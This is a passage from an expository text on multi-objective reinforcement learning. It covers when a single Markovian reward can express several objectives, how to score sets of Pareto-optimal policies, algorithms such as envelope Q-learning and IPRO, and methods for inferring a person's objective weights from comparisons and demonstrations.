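- **Temporal γ-indifference:** Putting the same experience t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

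The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee that the person maximises the expected value of some utility function. This already gives a reward of a kind, since the agent could receive the change in utility after each step. But that reward might depend on everything that had happened so far. The fifth axiom makes it Markovian, which means that it depends only on the latest experience. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

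$$u(t\cdot X) - u(t\cdot Y) = \gamma(t)\,\left[u(X)-u(Y)\right],$$

where t·X is the history X with t placed in front.

Non-linear functions of several objectives can break these axioms, and which one fails depends on how the person scores a policy. For example, a manager might want the highest average speed for which average safety is at least 5. The manager prefers policy D, with speed 1 and safety 10, to policy A, with speed 10 and safety 1, because A isn't safe enough. Mixing each policy half-and-half with D reverses this preference, because D mixed with itself is still D, while A mixed with D averages 5.5 on both objectives, which is safe enough and much faster. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a constraint on an average violates continuity.

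Average utility satisfies the first four axioms because it is an expected utility, but it can violate the fifth. Suppose the utility is the minimum of the undiscounted totals. Then (4, 4) beats (0, 5) by 4 when nothing comes before, but loses by 1 when (5, 0) comes first. The factor γ(t) would have to be −1/4, which the axiom doesn't allow. Adding the accumulated reward to the state, as Peng and colleagues do, avoids this problem but makes the set of states much larger.

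Researchers disagree about what such cases mean for the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constraints on averages don't always fit their notion of a goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) instead argues that biological drives often take the form of minimum criteria, so the violations are evidence that a single reward can't represent real goals. It accepts that multiple drives alone are not a problem, since a fixed function could combine them.

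The manager's rule doesn't seem irrational. Average safety over a thousand deliveries depends on all of them, so it makes sense to treat the whole record as the outcome. A utility function over whole records that assigns a very low value whenever average safety falls short would satisfy independence. The reward would then have to depend on previous deliveries. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much of the past a reward may depend on.

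Averages are not the only reason a reward can fail to express a goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markovian reward can express some tasks, and gives efficient algorithms for deciding whether a given task is one of them. Suppose a robot should turn different ways at two junctions, either left then right or right then left. A reward that makes both policies optimal makes either turn optimal at each junction, so turning left twice is optimal too. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom.

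They also have to connect preferences about histories with preferences about policies. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) identifies two assumptions that make this connection, one linking policies to outcomes and the other linking value to preference. Under the first, two policies that differ only in states they never reach must be equally good, because they produce the same histories.

### When one reward can replace several

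The axioms are hard to check for a particular problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a simpler test for multi-objective tasks. They define a task as a ranking of all policies based on their values on the objectives. A single Markovian reward expresses the task if it produces that ranking when the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor are unchanged. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if some weighted sum of the objectives gives the same ranking. The weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones.

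One direction is easy, since a weighted sum of the rewards is itself a reward. The proof of the other direction uses the same discounted action frequencies as Grand-Clément's proof about the polytope. If **d** is the list of a policy's frequencies, the value under the proposed single reward is linear in **d**, just as the value on each objective is:

$$V_i = \mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}, \qquad V = \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}.$$

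Two policies with the same value on every objective must tie in the ranking, so they must also have the same V. If a policy sometimes uses every action, the agent can shift its frequencies slightly in any direction that the transition probabilities permit. (Skalse and Abate's proof starts from an arbitrary policy, but this step needs one whose frequencies can shift in all these directions.) Any such shift that leaves every objective's value unchanged must also leave V unchanged. Because all these functions are linear, the same is true of large shifts.

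The last step is a standard fact of linear algebra. If a linear function stays constant whenever k other linear functions all stay constant, it is a weighted sum of those k functions. Therefore

$$V = w_1V_1 + w_2V_2 + \dots + w_kV_k,$$

up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Skalse and Abate compare this with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that if a group's utility is the same for any two lotteries that every member values equally, it must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

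Except in degenerate cases, the result excludes many natural rules. No single Markovian reward can rank policies by their worst objective, unless the same objective is the lowest for every policy. Such a reward also cannot express a strict order of priority among objectives, a count of how many objectives reach a threshold, or the manager's rule of maximising speed subject to a minimum level of safety.

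Matching the whole ranking of policies is a strong requirement. If the aim is only to make one particular deterministic policy optimal, a suitable reward always exists, such as one that gives 1 for every action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But writing such a reward requires knowing the policy in advance. Skalse and Abate argue that the whole ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

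This theorem concerns the utility of the average. For utilities of single runs, Skalse and Abate prove a related result for one objective. If two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other times a positive constant, plus another constant. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. An economist would model this with a utility that rises less and less steeply as the return grows, but no Markovian reward has a return that equals this utility for every possible run. Such a reward sometimes exists for a particular environment where only some runs can occur, but it may fail in a different environment.

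### Fitting weights to a person's choices

Researchers often treat the weights as a description of the person. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, calls the weights of a linear function an individual's preferences. Skalse and Abate's theorem gives this practice some support. If a person's ranking depends only on the listed objectives, and a single Markovian reward can express it, a weighted sum of those objectives can too, so a more complicated reward model would gain nothing.

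If the person's utility is not linear, the fitted weights can appear to work well but be badly wrong about some choices. For example, a customer might rank the robot's policies by min(speed, safety), which gives utilities of 6 for B, 4 for C, 3 for E, and 1 for A and D. Equal weights reproduce this customer's answers for eight of the ten pairs, including the tie between A and D, but they wrongly rank A and D above E. No weights can rank E above both, because E beats A only if the weight on speed is below about 0.36, and beats D only if it is above about 0.71. If B and C were unavailable, a robot using equal weights would choose A or D, the two policies this customer likes least.

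Skalse and Abate point out that most reward-learning algorithms fit a single Markovian reward, so they are misspecified for many multi-objective preferences. More answers wouldn't fix this, and neither would a larger neural network that still predicted such a reward. Skalse and Abate leave open how much utility an agent could lose because of the misspecification.

Fitted weights can still lead to the right policy in one environment and the wrong one in another. If the same customer cares about averages and the robot may randomise, the best policy is the mixture of B and D worth (6.4, 6.4). With a weight of 0.4 on speed, this mixture ties with B and D for the highest weighted sum. Now suppose a new motor doubles the speed of every policy. The best mixture becomes (8, 8), and the weight on speed that makes it optimal falls to 0.25. The customer's wishes haven't changed, so the weight depends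 on the environment as well as the customer.

A customer's choices reveal a utility for single runs if they compare recorded deliveries, and a utility for averages if they compare rows of averages. If the utility is linear, both kinds of choice lead to the same weights, so a researcher can pool them. If it is nonlinear, the two utilities can differ. For example, a customer whose utility is the minimum of the two objectives would give recordings of (10, 0) and (0, 10) a utility of 0 each, but would give their average, (5, 5), a utility of 5.

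## How algorithms find a set of Pareto-optimal policies

The delivery robot has only five deterministic policies, so its designer can list their values and cross out E by hand. A robot with 100 states and three actions in each has 3¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. An algorithm for such a robot has to find the Pareto-optimal policies without listing every policy.

The simplest way to find a set of Pareto-optimal policies is to pick several weightings of the objectives and train a separate agent for each. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) did this as a baseline for a simulated two-legged walker with objectives for speed and energy use. It trained 21 agents for 3 million steps each, or 63 million steps in total. A single network that handled all the weightings did about as well or better with 3 million steps in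 total.

### Measuring a set of policies

To compare algorithms, researchers need to score the sets of policies they find. The most common score is the hypervolume. It requires a reference point **q** that is worse than the policies of interest on every objective. (The reference point in the Tchebycheff formula is at the other end, above the policies.) Each policy covers the box between **q** and its own value vector, and the hypervolume is the size of the region that all the boxes cover together:

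$$\mathrm{HV}(S;\mathbf{q}) = \mathrm{volume}\left(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v}\in S}\,[q_1,v_1]\times\dots\times[q_n,v_n]\right).$$

For the delivery robot with **q** = (0, 0), policies A, B, C and D cover an area shaped like a staircase. Its height is 10 for speeds from 0 to 1, because of D, and 7.5 from 1 to 4, because of C. It is then 6 from 4 to 7 and 1 from 7 to 10. The hypervolume is 10 + 22.5 + 18 + 3 = 53.5. Adding E would not change it, since E's box lies inside B's.

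Expected utility over weights is the average, over randomly drawn weights, of the best weighted sum in the set:

$$\mathrm{EU}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\max_{\mathbf{v}\in S}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}\right].$$

Sparsity measures the gaps in the set, so lower values are better. It is calculated by sorting the policies' values on each objective, adding up the squared differences between neighbouring values across all objectives, and dividing the total by the number of policies minus one.

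| Policies found | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 42 | 6.50 | undefined |
| A, D | 19 | 7.75 | 162 |
| B, C | 48 | 6.75 | 11.25 |
| A, B, D | 49 | 7.86 | 43 |
| A, B, C, D | 53.5 | 7.86 | 20.2 |

(The expected utilities assume that every weight on speed from 0 to 1 is equally likely.)

The three scores can rank the same sets of policies very differently. B alone has more than twice the hypervolume of A and D together, but a lower expected utility. The pair B and C has the lowest sparsity in the table because the two policies are close to each other, but it offers little to someone who cares almost entirely about speed or safety. Adding C to the other three raises the hypervolume by 4.5 but leaves the expected utility unchanged, because C is not the best policy under any weighted sum.

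Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), losing B reduces the hypervolume by 15 and losing A reduces it by only 3. At (−10, −10), losing B still reduces it by 15, but losing A reduces it by 33. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) warns that the choice of reference point can distort results.

### One network for every weighting

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced envelope Q-learning, which researchers still use as a baseline. Ordinary Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In envelope Q-learning, a neural network takes the state and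 a set of objective weights as input and outputs a vector of values for each action, with one entry per objective.

For weights **w**, the network's estimate moves towards the target

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*,\mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w}').$$

The maximization is over both actions and the weights **w′** supplied to the network. An earlier method maximized over actions only, with **w′** fixed at **w**.

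Suppose the best continuation found so far from the next state is worth (3, 5) when the weight on speed is 0.5, and (7, 6) when the weight is 0.6. The earlier method would update the 0.5 case using (3, 5), which scores 4 at equal weights. The envelope update compares both vectors at equal weights and uses (7, 6), which scores 6.5. This is possible only because the network stores vectors, which the algorithm can score again under any weights.

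The wider maximization doesn't change the final answer. For fixed **w**, let U(s) be the highest weighted value among all the estimates for state s, whichever weights they were stored under. An exact update of every estimate replaces U(s) with

$$\max_a\left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[U(s')\right]\right),$$

which is the right-hand side of the ordinary Bellman equation for the reward **w**·**r**. Repeated updates therefore converge to the best weighted value for every choice of weights, in line with Yang and colleagues' convergence theorem. Maximizing over actions alone converges to the same values. The benefit comes earlier, while the estimates are incomplete, because a discovery made under one weighting is immediately available to the others.

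The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw random weights, and mostly take the action with the highest weighted value, with an occasional random action.
2. Store each state, action, reward vector and next state.
3. Draw a batch of stored steps and a fresh batch of weights, and compute the target for every pairing of the two. A stored step is useful for any weights, because the weights affect neither the rewards nor the transitions.
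4. Adjust the network towards the targets. Early in training the loss compares whole vectors, and it gradually shifts to comparing weighted sums.

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on four tasks. In the fruit tree task, an agent walks down a binary tree to one of 64 leaves, each holding a fruit with different amounts of six nutrients. Every leaf is the best one for some weights. The score combines the share of the agent's solutions that are optimal with the share of optimal solutions that it finds. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.987, and the version that maximizes over actions alone scored 0.914. In a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, average utility over 500 episodes with random weights was 321 for envelope Q-learning and 163 for the other version, though results varied widely between training runs. In a restaurant-booking dialogue task, which traded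 success against brevity, the results were closer, at 2.65 and 2.38.

The trained network can also help identify unknown weights if the agent receives a single score for each step of a new task. The agent searches for the weights whose policy earns the highest score. When only protein counted in the fruit tree, this search put 0.96 of the weight on protein after 15 episodes. It was less reliable in Mario. Yang and colleagues made five versions of the game that each rewarded one objective, and after 100 episodes the right objective had the largest weight in only three of them.

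### One region of the front at a time

Envelope Q-learning relies on weighted sums, so it can't find policy C if the robot must behave deterministically. Röpke and colleagues designed Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO) to find such policies as well. It breaks the problem into a series of single-objective searches, each confined to one region of the graph. For the delivery robot, the searches would go as follows:

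1. Maximize each objective alone. This yields A and D, so no policy exceeds 10 on either objective. Any other Pareto-optimal policy must lie inside the square from (1, 1) to (10, 10).
2. Search for a Pareto-optimal policy above (1, 1) on both objectives. This yields B.
3. Discard everything that B dominates. Discard everything above B on both objectives too, since any such policy would dominate B. Two rectangles remain, one with speeds from 1 to 7 and safety from 6 to 10, and one with speeds from 7 to 10 and safety from 1 to 6.
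4. Search the larger rectangle. This yields C and splits the rectangle into two smaller ones.
5. Search the three remaining rectangles. All three searches fail, so the front is complete.

Each search starts from the lower corner **q** of its region and maximizes

$$\min_i \lambda_i\,(V_i^\pi - q_i) \;+\; \rho\sum_i \lambda_i\,(V_i^\pi - q_i),$$

where the λs put the objectives on a common scale and ρ is a small positive number that breaks ties. This is the Tchebycheff idea in reverse, since it measures how far a policy rises above a low point instead of how far it falls short of a high one. B rises above (1, 1) by 6 and 5, so its smaller gain is 5. The smaller gain is 3 for C and 2 for E, so the search picks B.

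As it runs, IPRO also bounds how far any undiscovered Pareto-optimal policy can be from the policies it has found. After IPRO finds B and C, the upper corners of the remaining rectangles are (4, 10), (7, 7.5) and (10, 6). Every undiscovered Pareto-optimal policy lies below one of these corners. The corner furthest from a known policy is (10, 6), which exceeds B by 3 on speed. So any missing policy is within 3 units, on every objective, of one already found. A user who considers 3 units close enough can stop the search.

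Röpke and colleagues prove that this bound never increases, and that for any tolerance τ above zero the algorithm finishes within

$$\prod_j k_j - \prod_j (k_j - 1)$$

searches, where $k_j$ is the width of the box on objective j divided by τ and rounded up. For a box nine units wide and a tolerance of 1, this is at most 17 searches with two objectives and 26,281 with five.

The guarantee assumes that every search finds a suitable policy whenever one exists. For deterministic policies with memory, an exact search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. The experiments therefore used three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, with the reward collected so far as an extra input. If a later search finds a policy in a region that IPRO had already closed, the algorithm corrects its record. Röpke (2026) notes in *Thinking in Trade-Offs* that linear programming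 could make the search exact in a finite problem with known dynamics. That method works with action frequencies, so it applies to policies that may randomize.

The experiments used three simulated tasks. In Deep Sea Treasure, the agent steers a submarine and balances collecting treasure against saving fuel. In Minecart, it drives a cart to collect two kinds of ore while saving fuel. In Reacher, it controls an arm that should stay close to four balls at once. The table shows how far each algorithm's final set was from the worst-covered Pareto-optimal policy, averaged over five runs, so lower values are better.

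| Algorithm | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

Envelope Q-learning did well on Minecart, whose designers gave it a front without dents, and badly on Deep Sea Treasure, whose front has dents. Yang and colleagues had tested the algorithm on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with the dents removed, where it scored 0.994 out of 1. Pareto Conditioned Networks, which train one network to aim for a requested return, can handle dents but were designed for environments without randomness. IPRO assumes neither a front without dents nor an environment without randomness, but it needs more experience because it learns one policy per search, while the other methods learn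 many at once.

### Exact fronts when the model is known

If the designer knows all the transition probabilities and rewards, the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error. When policies may randomize, neighbouring corners of the front normally differ only in the action taken in one state. An algorithm can therefore start at one corner, check the policies that change one action, move to a neighbour on the front, and repeat. For the robot with 100 states and three actions, there are at most 200 policies to check at each corner.

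Luo and Pappas apply this structure to a sensor that watches an unstable mechanical arm and reports to a distant receiver over an unreliable channel. The objectives are to keep the receiver's average error low and to transmit rarely. The state is the time since the last successful report. For any penalty per transmission, the best policy is to transmit once that time reaches a threshold, such as five steps. Each threshold's neighbours on the front are the next threshold up and the next one down, so finding the exact front only requires evaluating the thresholds in order.

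Searching over weights would be wasteful here. When 30% of transmissions got through, one threshold was best for every weight between 108.7 and 178.1, so every search in that range would return the same policy. When Luo and Pappas added a non-linear penalty for hardware wear, the best policy lay on an edge between two thresholds and could not be singled out by any one weight.

This approach finds the whole front exactly, but it needs a finite model that the designer knows completely. The threshold shortcut also depends on the structure of this problem.

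### Learning before the weights are known

Reward-free reinforcement learning prepares an agent for any reward that someone might supply later. It separates where a policy goes from how good those places are. Let M(s, a, s′, a′) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy will take action a′ in state s′ after starting with action a in state s. Then

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M(s,a,s',a')\,R(s',a').$$

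M doesn't depend on the reward, so an agent can learn it in advance. The forward-backward method, which Chen and colleagues build on, approximates M by the product of two networks, **F**(s, a, **z**)·**B**(s′, a′), where **z** is a list of numbers that identifies a policy. The sum then simplifies to

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{z}, \qquad \mathbf{z} = \sum_{s',a'}\mathbf{B}(s',a')\,R(s',a').$$

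When a user chooses weights **w**, the agent sets the reward to R = **w**·**r**, estimates **z** from stored steps, and takes the action with the highest Q-value.

The original forward-backward method trained on random values of **z**, which mostly corresponded to rewards that no user of these tasks would want. Its average utility was about 1,260 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with objectives for speed and energy. Chen and colleagues instead computed **z** from random weights and small random batches of stored rewards, and added a loss based on the observed reward vectors. Their version reached 7,690 on HalfCheetah after 3 million steps, compared with 6,850 for the best competing method, but on the two-legged walker it scored 1,870, slightly below the best competitor's 1,920.

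It could also take on a new objective without retraining. An agent trained on a hopping robot with objectives for speed and energy scored 1,770 when jump height was added at test time, compared with 2,360 for an agent trained on all three. But the method relies on observed rewards more than its origins in reward-free reinforcement learning suggest. When Chen and colleagues removed the loss based on those rewards in a task with a four-legged robot, average utility fell from more than 3,000 to below zero.

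Qiu and colleagues prove a related result for the Tchebycheff formula. An agent can explore once, without any weights, and afterwards compute a nearly optimal policy for whatever weights a user chooses. The exploration needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much exploration. The rewards the agent sees can be noisy, but it has to see one for each objective.

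### What every method starts with

| Method | Rewards | Trade-offs to cover | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope Q-learning | A vector after each step | A distribution over weights | Learned by trial and error |
| IPRO | A vector after each step | The whole front, to a chosen tolerance | Learned in the experiments |
| Exact computation | A complete table | The whole front | Fully known |
| Chen and colleagues' method | A vector for each stored step | A distribution over weights | Learned by trial and error |

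All four methods therefore need numerical rewards for each objective. For the delivery robot, someone must already have decided how much safety reward it loses for brushing past a patient, and the robot must receive that number each time it does so. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a partial exception, since it replaces the rewards with a teacher's comparisons under stated weights.

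Someone must also have decided how many objectives there are and what each one means. The experimenters could add jump height to the hopping robot's objectives after training only because they had a formula for it. If customers also care about noise but nobody has listed it as an objective, none of these algorithms will detect that.

Using these methods also requires deciding which trade-offs to cover. Experiments typically draw weights uniformly, which assumes that customers' preferences are distributed the same way. IPRO and exact computation avoid this assumption by covering the whole Pareto front, but someone still has to choose a policy from the result unless the agent learns the weights from comparisons.

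The scores also depend on the true rewards, since hypervolume is calculated from value vectors. Suppose the designers had only an estimate of safety, which put policy A's safety at 5 instead of 1. The hypervolume of A, B, C and D would come out as 65.5 instead of 53.5, although the robot's behavior would be the same. Expected utility and sparsity have the same weakness. In a simulator, researchers can still score an agent that never sees the rewards, because they wrote the reward functions, but they can't do this for a customer whose idea of safety nobody has written down.

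## Learning the weights when the objectives' rewards are known

Suppose the delivery robot's designers have the table of speed and safety values, and a customer's utility is a weighted sum of the two. The only unknown is w, the weight on speed. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) calls this the dual of its own problem, in which the objectives' rewards are also unknown. Knowing the rewards makes the problem much easier, because each comparison then gives information only about the weights.

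### How each answer narrows the weights

If the customer prefers B to A, then B has the higher weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{V}^B - \mathbf{V}^A) > 0.$$

B has 3 units less speed than A and 5 units more safety, so the customer's preference for B over A means that −3w + 5(1 − w) > 0, or w < 0.625. If the customer also prefers B to D, then 6w − 4(1 − w) > 0, so w > 0.4. B is the best of the five policies for every w between 0.4 and 0.625, so these two answers are enough to choose B without determining w exactly.

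A third answer could narrow this range without changing which policy is best. A and D tie at w = 0.5, so the customer's choice between them would show which side of 0.5 the weight is on, but B is the best policy on both sides. The answer would matter only if the designers added another policy, such as one with speed 9 and safety 4, which beats B exactly when w is above 0.5. How precisely the robot needs to know the weights depends on which policies are available.

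With more objectives, each answer confines the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. The weights that fit all the answers form a convex region with flat sides, and each new answer can cut a piece off it. People make mistakes, so in practice the Bradley–Terry model makes weights on the wrong side less likely instead of ruling them out. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences between value vectors. This regression has no misleading local optima and only about as many unknowns as there are objectives.

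Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose questions to improve the final behaviour. Their method considers pairs of paths that are each optimal for some plausible weights, and asks about the pair for which following one path would be worst if the other were the right one. In one test, a simulated robot crossed a site with 18 areas that a user wanted it to use or avoid, which made 19 weights including the one for travel time. After five questions to a simulated user, the robot had found an optimal path in nearly all trials, even though its estimates of the weights were still poor. A rival method that tried to reduce uncertainty about the weights estimated them no better, and after eight questions its paths were still about 15% worse than the best ones on average.

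Questions about very different paths are also easier to answer. In a driving task, the simulated user gave the right answer 94% of the time with this method and 84% with the rival method. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) follows a similar principle. It treats two rewards as equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour, or to the same ranking of behaviours, and skips questions that could only distinguish between equivalent rewards.

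However, weights that are good enough for one task may not be for another. In the 19-weight test, the learned weights' performance on one route did not predict their performance on others, because each route passed through only some of the areas. In the driving task, whose four features mattered in every scenario, the correlation between errors in training and errors in new scenarios was 0.92.

### An algorithm with a guarantee

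*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that works for any number of objectives. It requires a "do nothing" policy that scores zero on every objective and a complete model of the environment, so that it can compute the best policy for any weights. The user compares two policies and picks one, or calls them indistinguishable if their utilities differ by no more than a small threshold ε.

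Suppose a customer's true weight on speed is 0.55 and the threshold is 0.05. The algorithm would go roughly as follows:

1. **Choose a benchmark.** Compute the best policy for each objective alone, and ask the customer to compare them. For the robot these are A and D, with utilities of 5.95 and 5.05, so A becomes the benchmark.
2. **Complete the basis.** Add policies until every attainable value vector is a combination of theirs. At each step, pick the policy that reaches furthest in a direction the earlier ones don't cover. For the robot this is D. This step needs no questions.
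3. **Estimate the ratios.** The customer's choice of A over D doesn't show how much better A is. So compare D with a mixture that follows A with some probability and otherwise does nothing. The customer prefers D when that probability is 50% or 75%, the mixture at 87.5%, and D again at 81.25%. At about 84.4% the customer can't tell them apart, so D is worth about 0.844 times as much as A.
4. **Solve for the weights.** This ratio gives the linear equation 0.844(1 + 9w) = 10 − 9w, so w is about 0.552.
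5. **Plan.** Compute the best policy for those weights, which is B.

With k objectives there are at most k − 1 ratios, and the binary search for each takes a number of questions proportional to log(k/ε). The total is on the order of

$$k \log\frac{k}{\epsilon},$$

which is quasilinear in k. In other words, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

Shao and colleagues prove that the utility lost by using the estimated weights is at most proportional to $\epsilon^{1/3}$ for a fixed number of objectives. Halving this bound would require the user to notice differences eight times smaller. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in the values. A second version of the algorithm ignores directions in which policies barely differ, and its bound grows only as $k^{13/6}$. Whether the dependence on $\epsilon$ can be improved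 is an open question.

The algorithm can estimate a weight badly and still find a good policy. Suppose the basis policies have values (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, η), where η is tiny. The user can't distinguish the first from the third, so the estimate of the third weight may be far off. But step 2 chose the third policy because its value extends furthest in the third direction, so no other policy can gain or lose much in that direction either.

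The guarantee depends on people answering odd questions, such as how D compares with a robot that follows A on 84.4% of runs and stays parked on the rest. For choosing coffee beans, Shao and colleagues suggest diluting the coffee with water. A parked robot doesn't hit anyone, so giving it a safety value of zero makes sense only if the robot earns safety reward by delivering safely. The algorithm also assumes that users never make mistakes about differences larger than ε. One wrong answer could send the binary search into the wrong half of the range.

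### Why a single run can mislead

People can't easily judge a policy from a list of states and actions, and showing them one recorded run of each policy may not reveal which they would prefer overall. Suppose one policy produces either a good run or a bad one at random, and another always produces a mediocre run. Someone who sees one run of each will choose the first policy if its run happened to be good and the second if it was bad.

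Shao and colleagues instead represent each policy by a small set of runs, each with a probability. For a trip to the airport, the set for driving might be a 40-minute trip with 90% probability and a three-hour trip, because of an accident, with 10% probability. The subway always takes an hour. Driving is slightly faster on average, at 54 minutes, but a traveller who sees the set can also take the risk of a long delay into account.

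The weighted average of the runs must equal the policy's value. Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that k + 1 runs are enough for k objectives, so the delivery robot needs at most three. Listing every possible run and then shortening the list would take too long, because the number of runs can grow exponentially with their length. The algorithm therefore extends the runs one step at a time and cuts the set back to k + 1 after each step.

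A random sample of runs would be simpler, but it could easily miss rare events. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing no crash, and a customer who cares only about crashes would see nothing to object to. The weighted set preserves the average safety exactly but not the full range of outcomes, so it could mislead a customer who judges each delivery separately with a non-linear utility.

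### Utilities that are not weighted sums

If a customer ranks policies by the lower of their speed and safety scores, no set of weights will fit all the customer's answers. Learning that customer's preferences requires a more flexible model.

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, assume only that utility rises with each objective. They model utility with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which estimates the utility of any value vector and how uncertain that estimate is. The process treats options with similar values as likely to have similar utilities, so each answer also helps estimate the utility of options the person hasn't seen. The next question is about the attainable option with the largest expected improvement on the best one so far, which favours options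 whose estimated utility is high or very uncertain.

Zintgraf and colleagues use the assumption that utility rises with each objective in two ways. They start by guessing that utility is an equally weighted sum of the objectives. They also add imaginary comparisons in which every option shown to the person beats one with the worst value on every objective and loses to one with the best value on every objective. In simulations with five objectives, the initial guess helped at first but eventually made the results worse if kept, so they removed it after five questions.

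They also tested alternatives to pairwise questions, in which the person compares the current favourite with one new option. One alternative was ranking, in which the person inserts each new option into an ordered list. Over 100 simulated runs, ranking generally found the best options, and the pairwise format did worse than all the alternatives.

This advantage did not appear in an online study with 50 responses, in which participants chose between job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. They answered on behalf of a fictional person whose preferences the researchers had described, so the researchers could calculate the utility of each choice. All the question formats led to similar utilities. Most participants preferred ranking, although they answered only eight to ten ranking questions a minute, compared with about 15 pairwise questions.

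The researchers also tried the system with two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam. A simulator had scored 256 settings for traffic control in a busy area on 11 objectives, such as delays and queue lengths in different directions. Only 75 were not Pareto-dominated. With ranking, one expert looked at eight settings and the other at twelve, and both chose the same one. With pairwise questions, they looked at 22 and 20 and chose different ones. Nobody knew the experts' true utilities, so the trial could not show whether any of these choices was the best available.

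### Demonstrations and instructions

A demonstration can give more information than a comparison. If a customer steers the robot through policy B because they prefer it to every alternative, that one demonstration puts w between 0.4 and 0.625. But the customer has to be able to carry out the preferred policy, or something close to it.

In *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023) turn this inference into a supervised learning problem. They first train an agent that can act according to any weights. Then they run it with many different weights, record the total reward on each objective, and train a second network to predict the weights from those totals. They add wasted steps to three quarters of the training examples so that the network would work on inefficient demonstrations too.

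One test used a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten Pareto-optimal policies, one for each treasure. The policy for the most distant treasure is optimal for any treasure weight from 0.51 to 1, while another is optimal only from 0.06 to 0.07. The network's estimate fell in the right range for all ten policies, with both perfect and imperfect demonstrations. Two earlier methods were right for eight or nine of the ten. In a harder task with several kinds of item to collect, the network estimated the weight on red items as 0.07 in one scenario, when the true weight was 0.30. All the demonstrations came from trained agents, so the tests do not show how well the method works with human demonstrations.

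In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) collected demonstrations and answers from people. Their simulated robot searches a house for an object, and its five objectives are to save time, take a short path, explore the house, see many objects and stay safe. They trained one policy on random weights, so adapting it to a new user only requires five weights. They inferred these from a demonstration, from comparisons, or from a written instruction that ChatGPT translated into weights.

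The group comparisons in the table below are between sets of runs. All the runs in a set used the same weights, which makes the difference between sets easier to see. Similarity is the cosine between the inferred weights and weights chosen by experts, where 1 means identical proportions. To measure the win rate, people read a scenario and chose between a run produced for it and one produced for a different scenario, so random choices would give 0.5.

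| Source of the weights | Similarity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| 1 instruction, with step-by-step reasoning by ChatGPT | 0.614 | 0.600 |

Comparing single runs worked badly. After 50 comparisons, the estimated weights were less accurate than five equal weights, which need no preference data and guarantee a similarity of at least 0.447 when the true weights are non-negative. The similarity reached 0.897 only after 500 comparisons. The written instruction produced less accurate weights than the demonstration but a higher win rate, another sign that more accurate weights don't always produce more suitable behaviour. The best win rate was only 0.65, so people often preferred the run meant for another scenario.

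### Objectives written by a language model

All these methods need someone to write a reward for each objective. *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration* (Liu, Kong and Zhang, 2026) instead uses a language model to write several reward functions for a robot task. It then fits the weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, to people's preference data using the standard techniques for learning a single reward.

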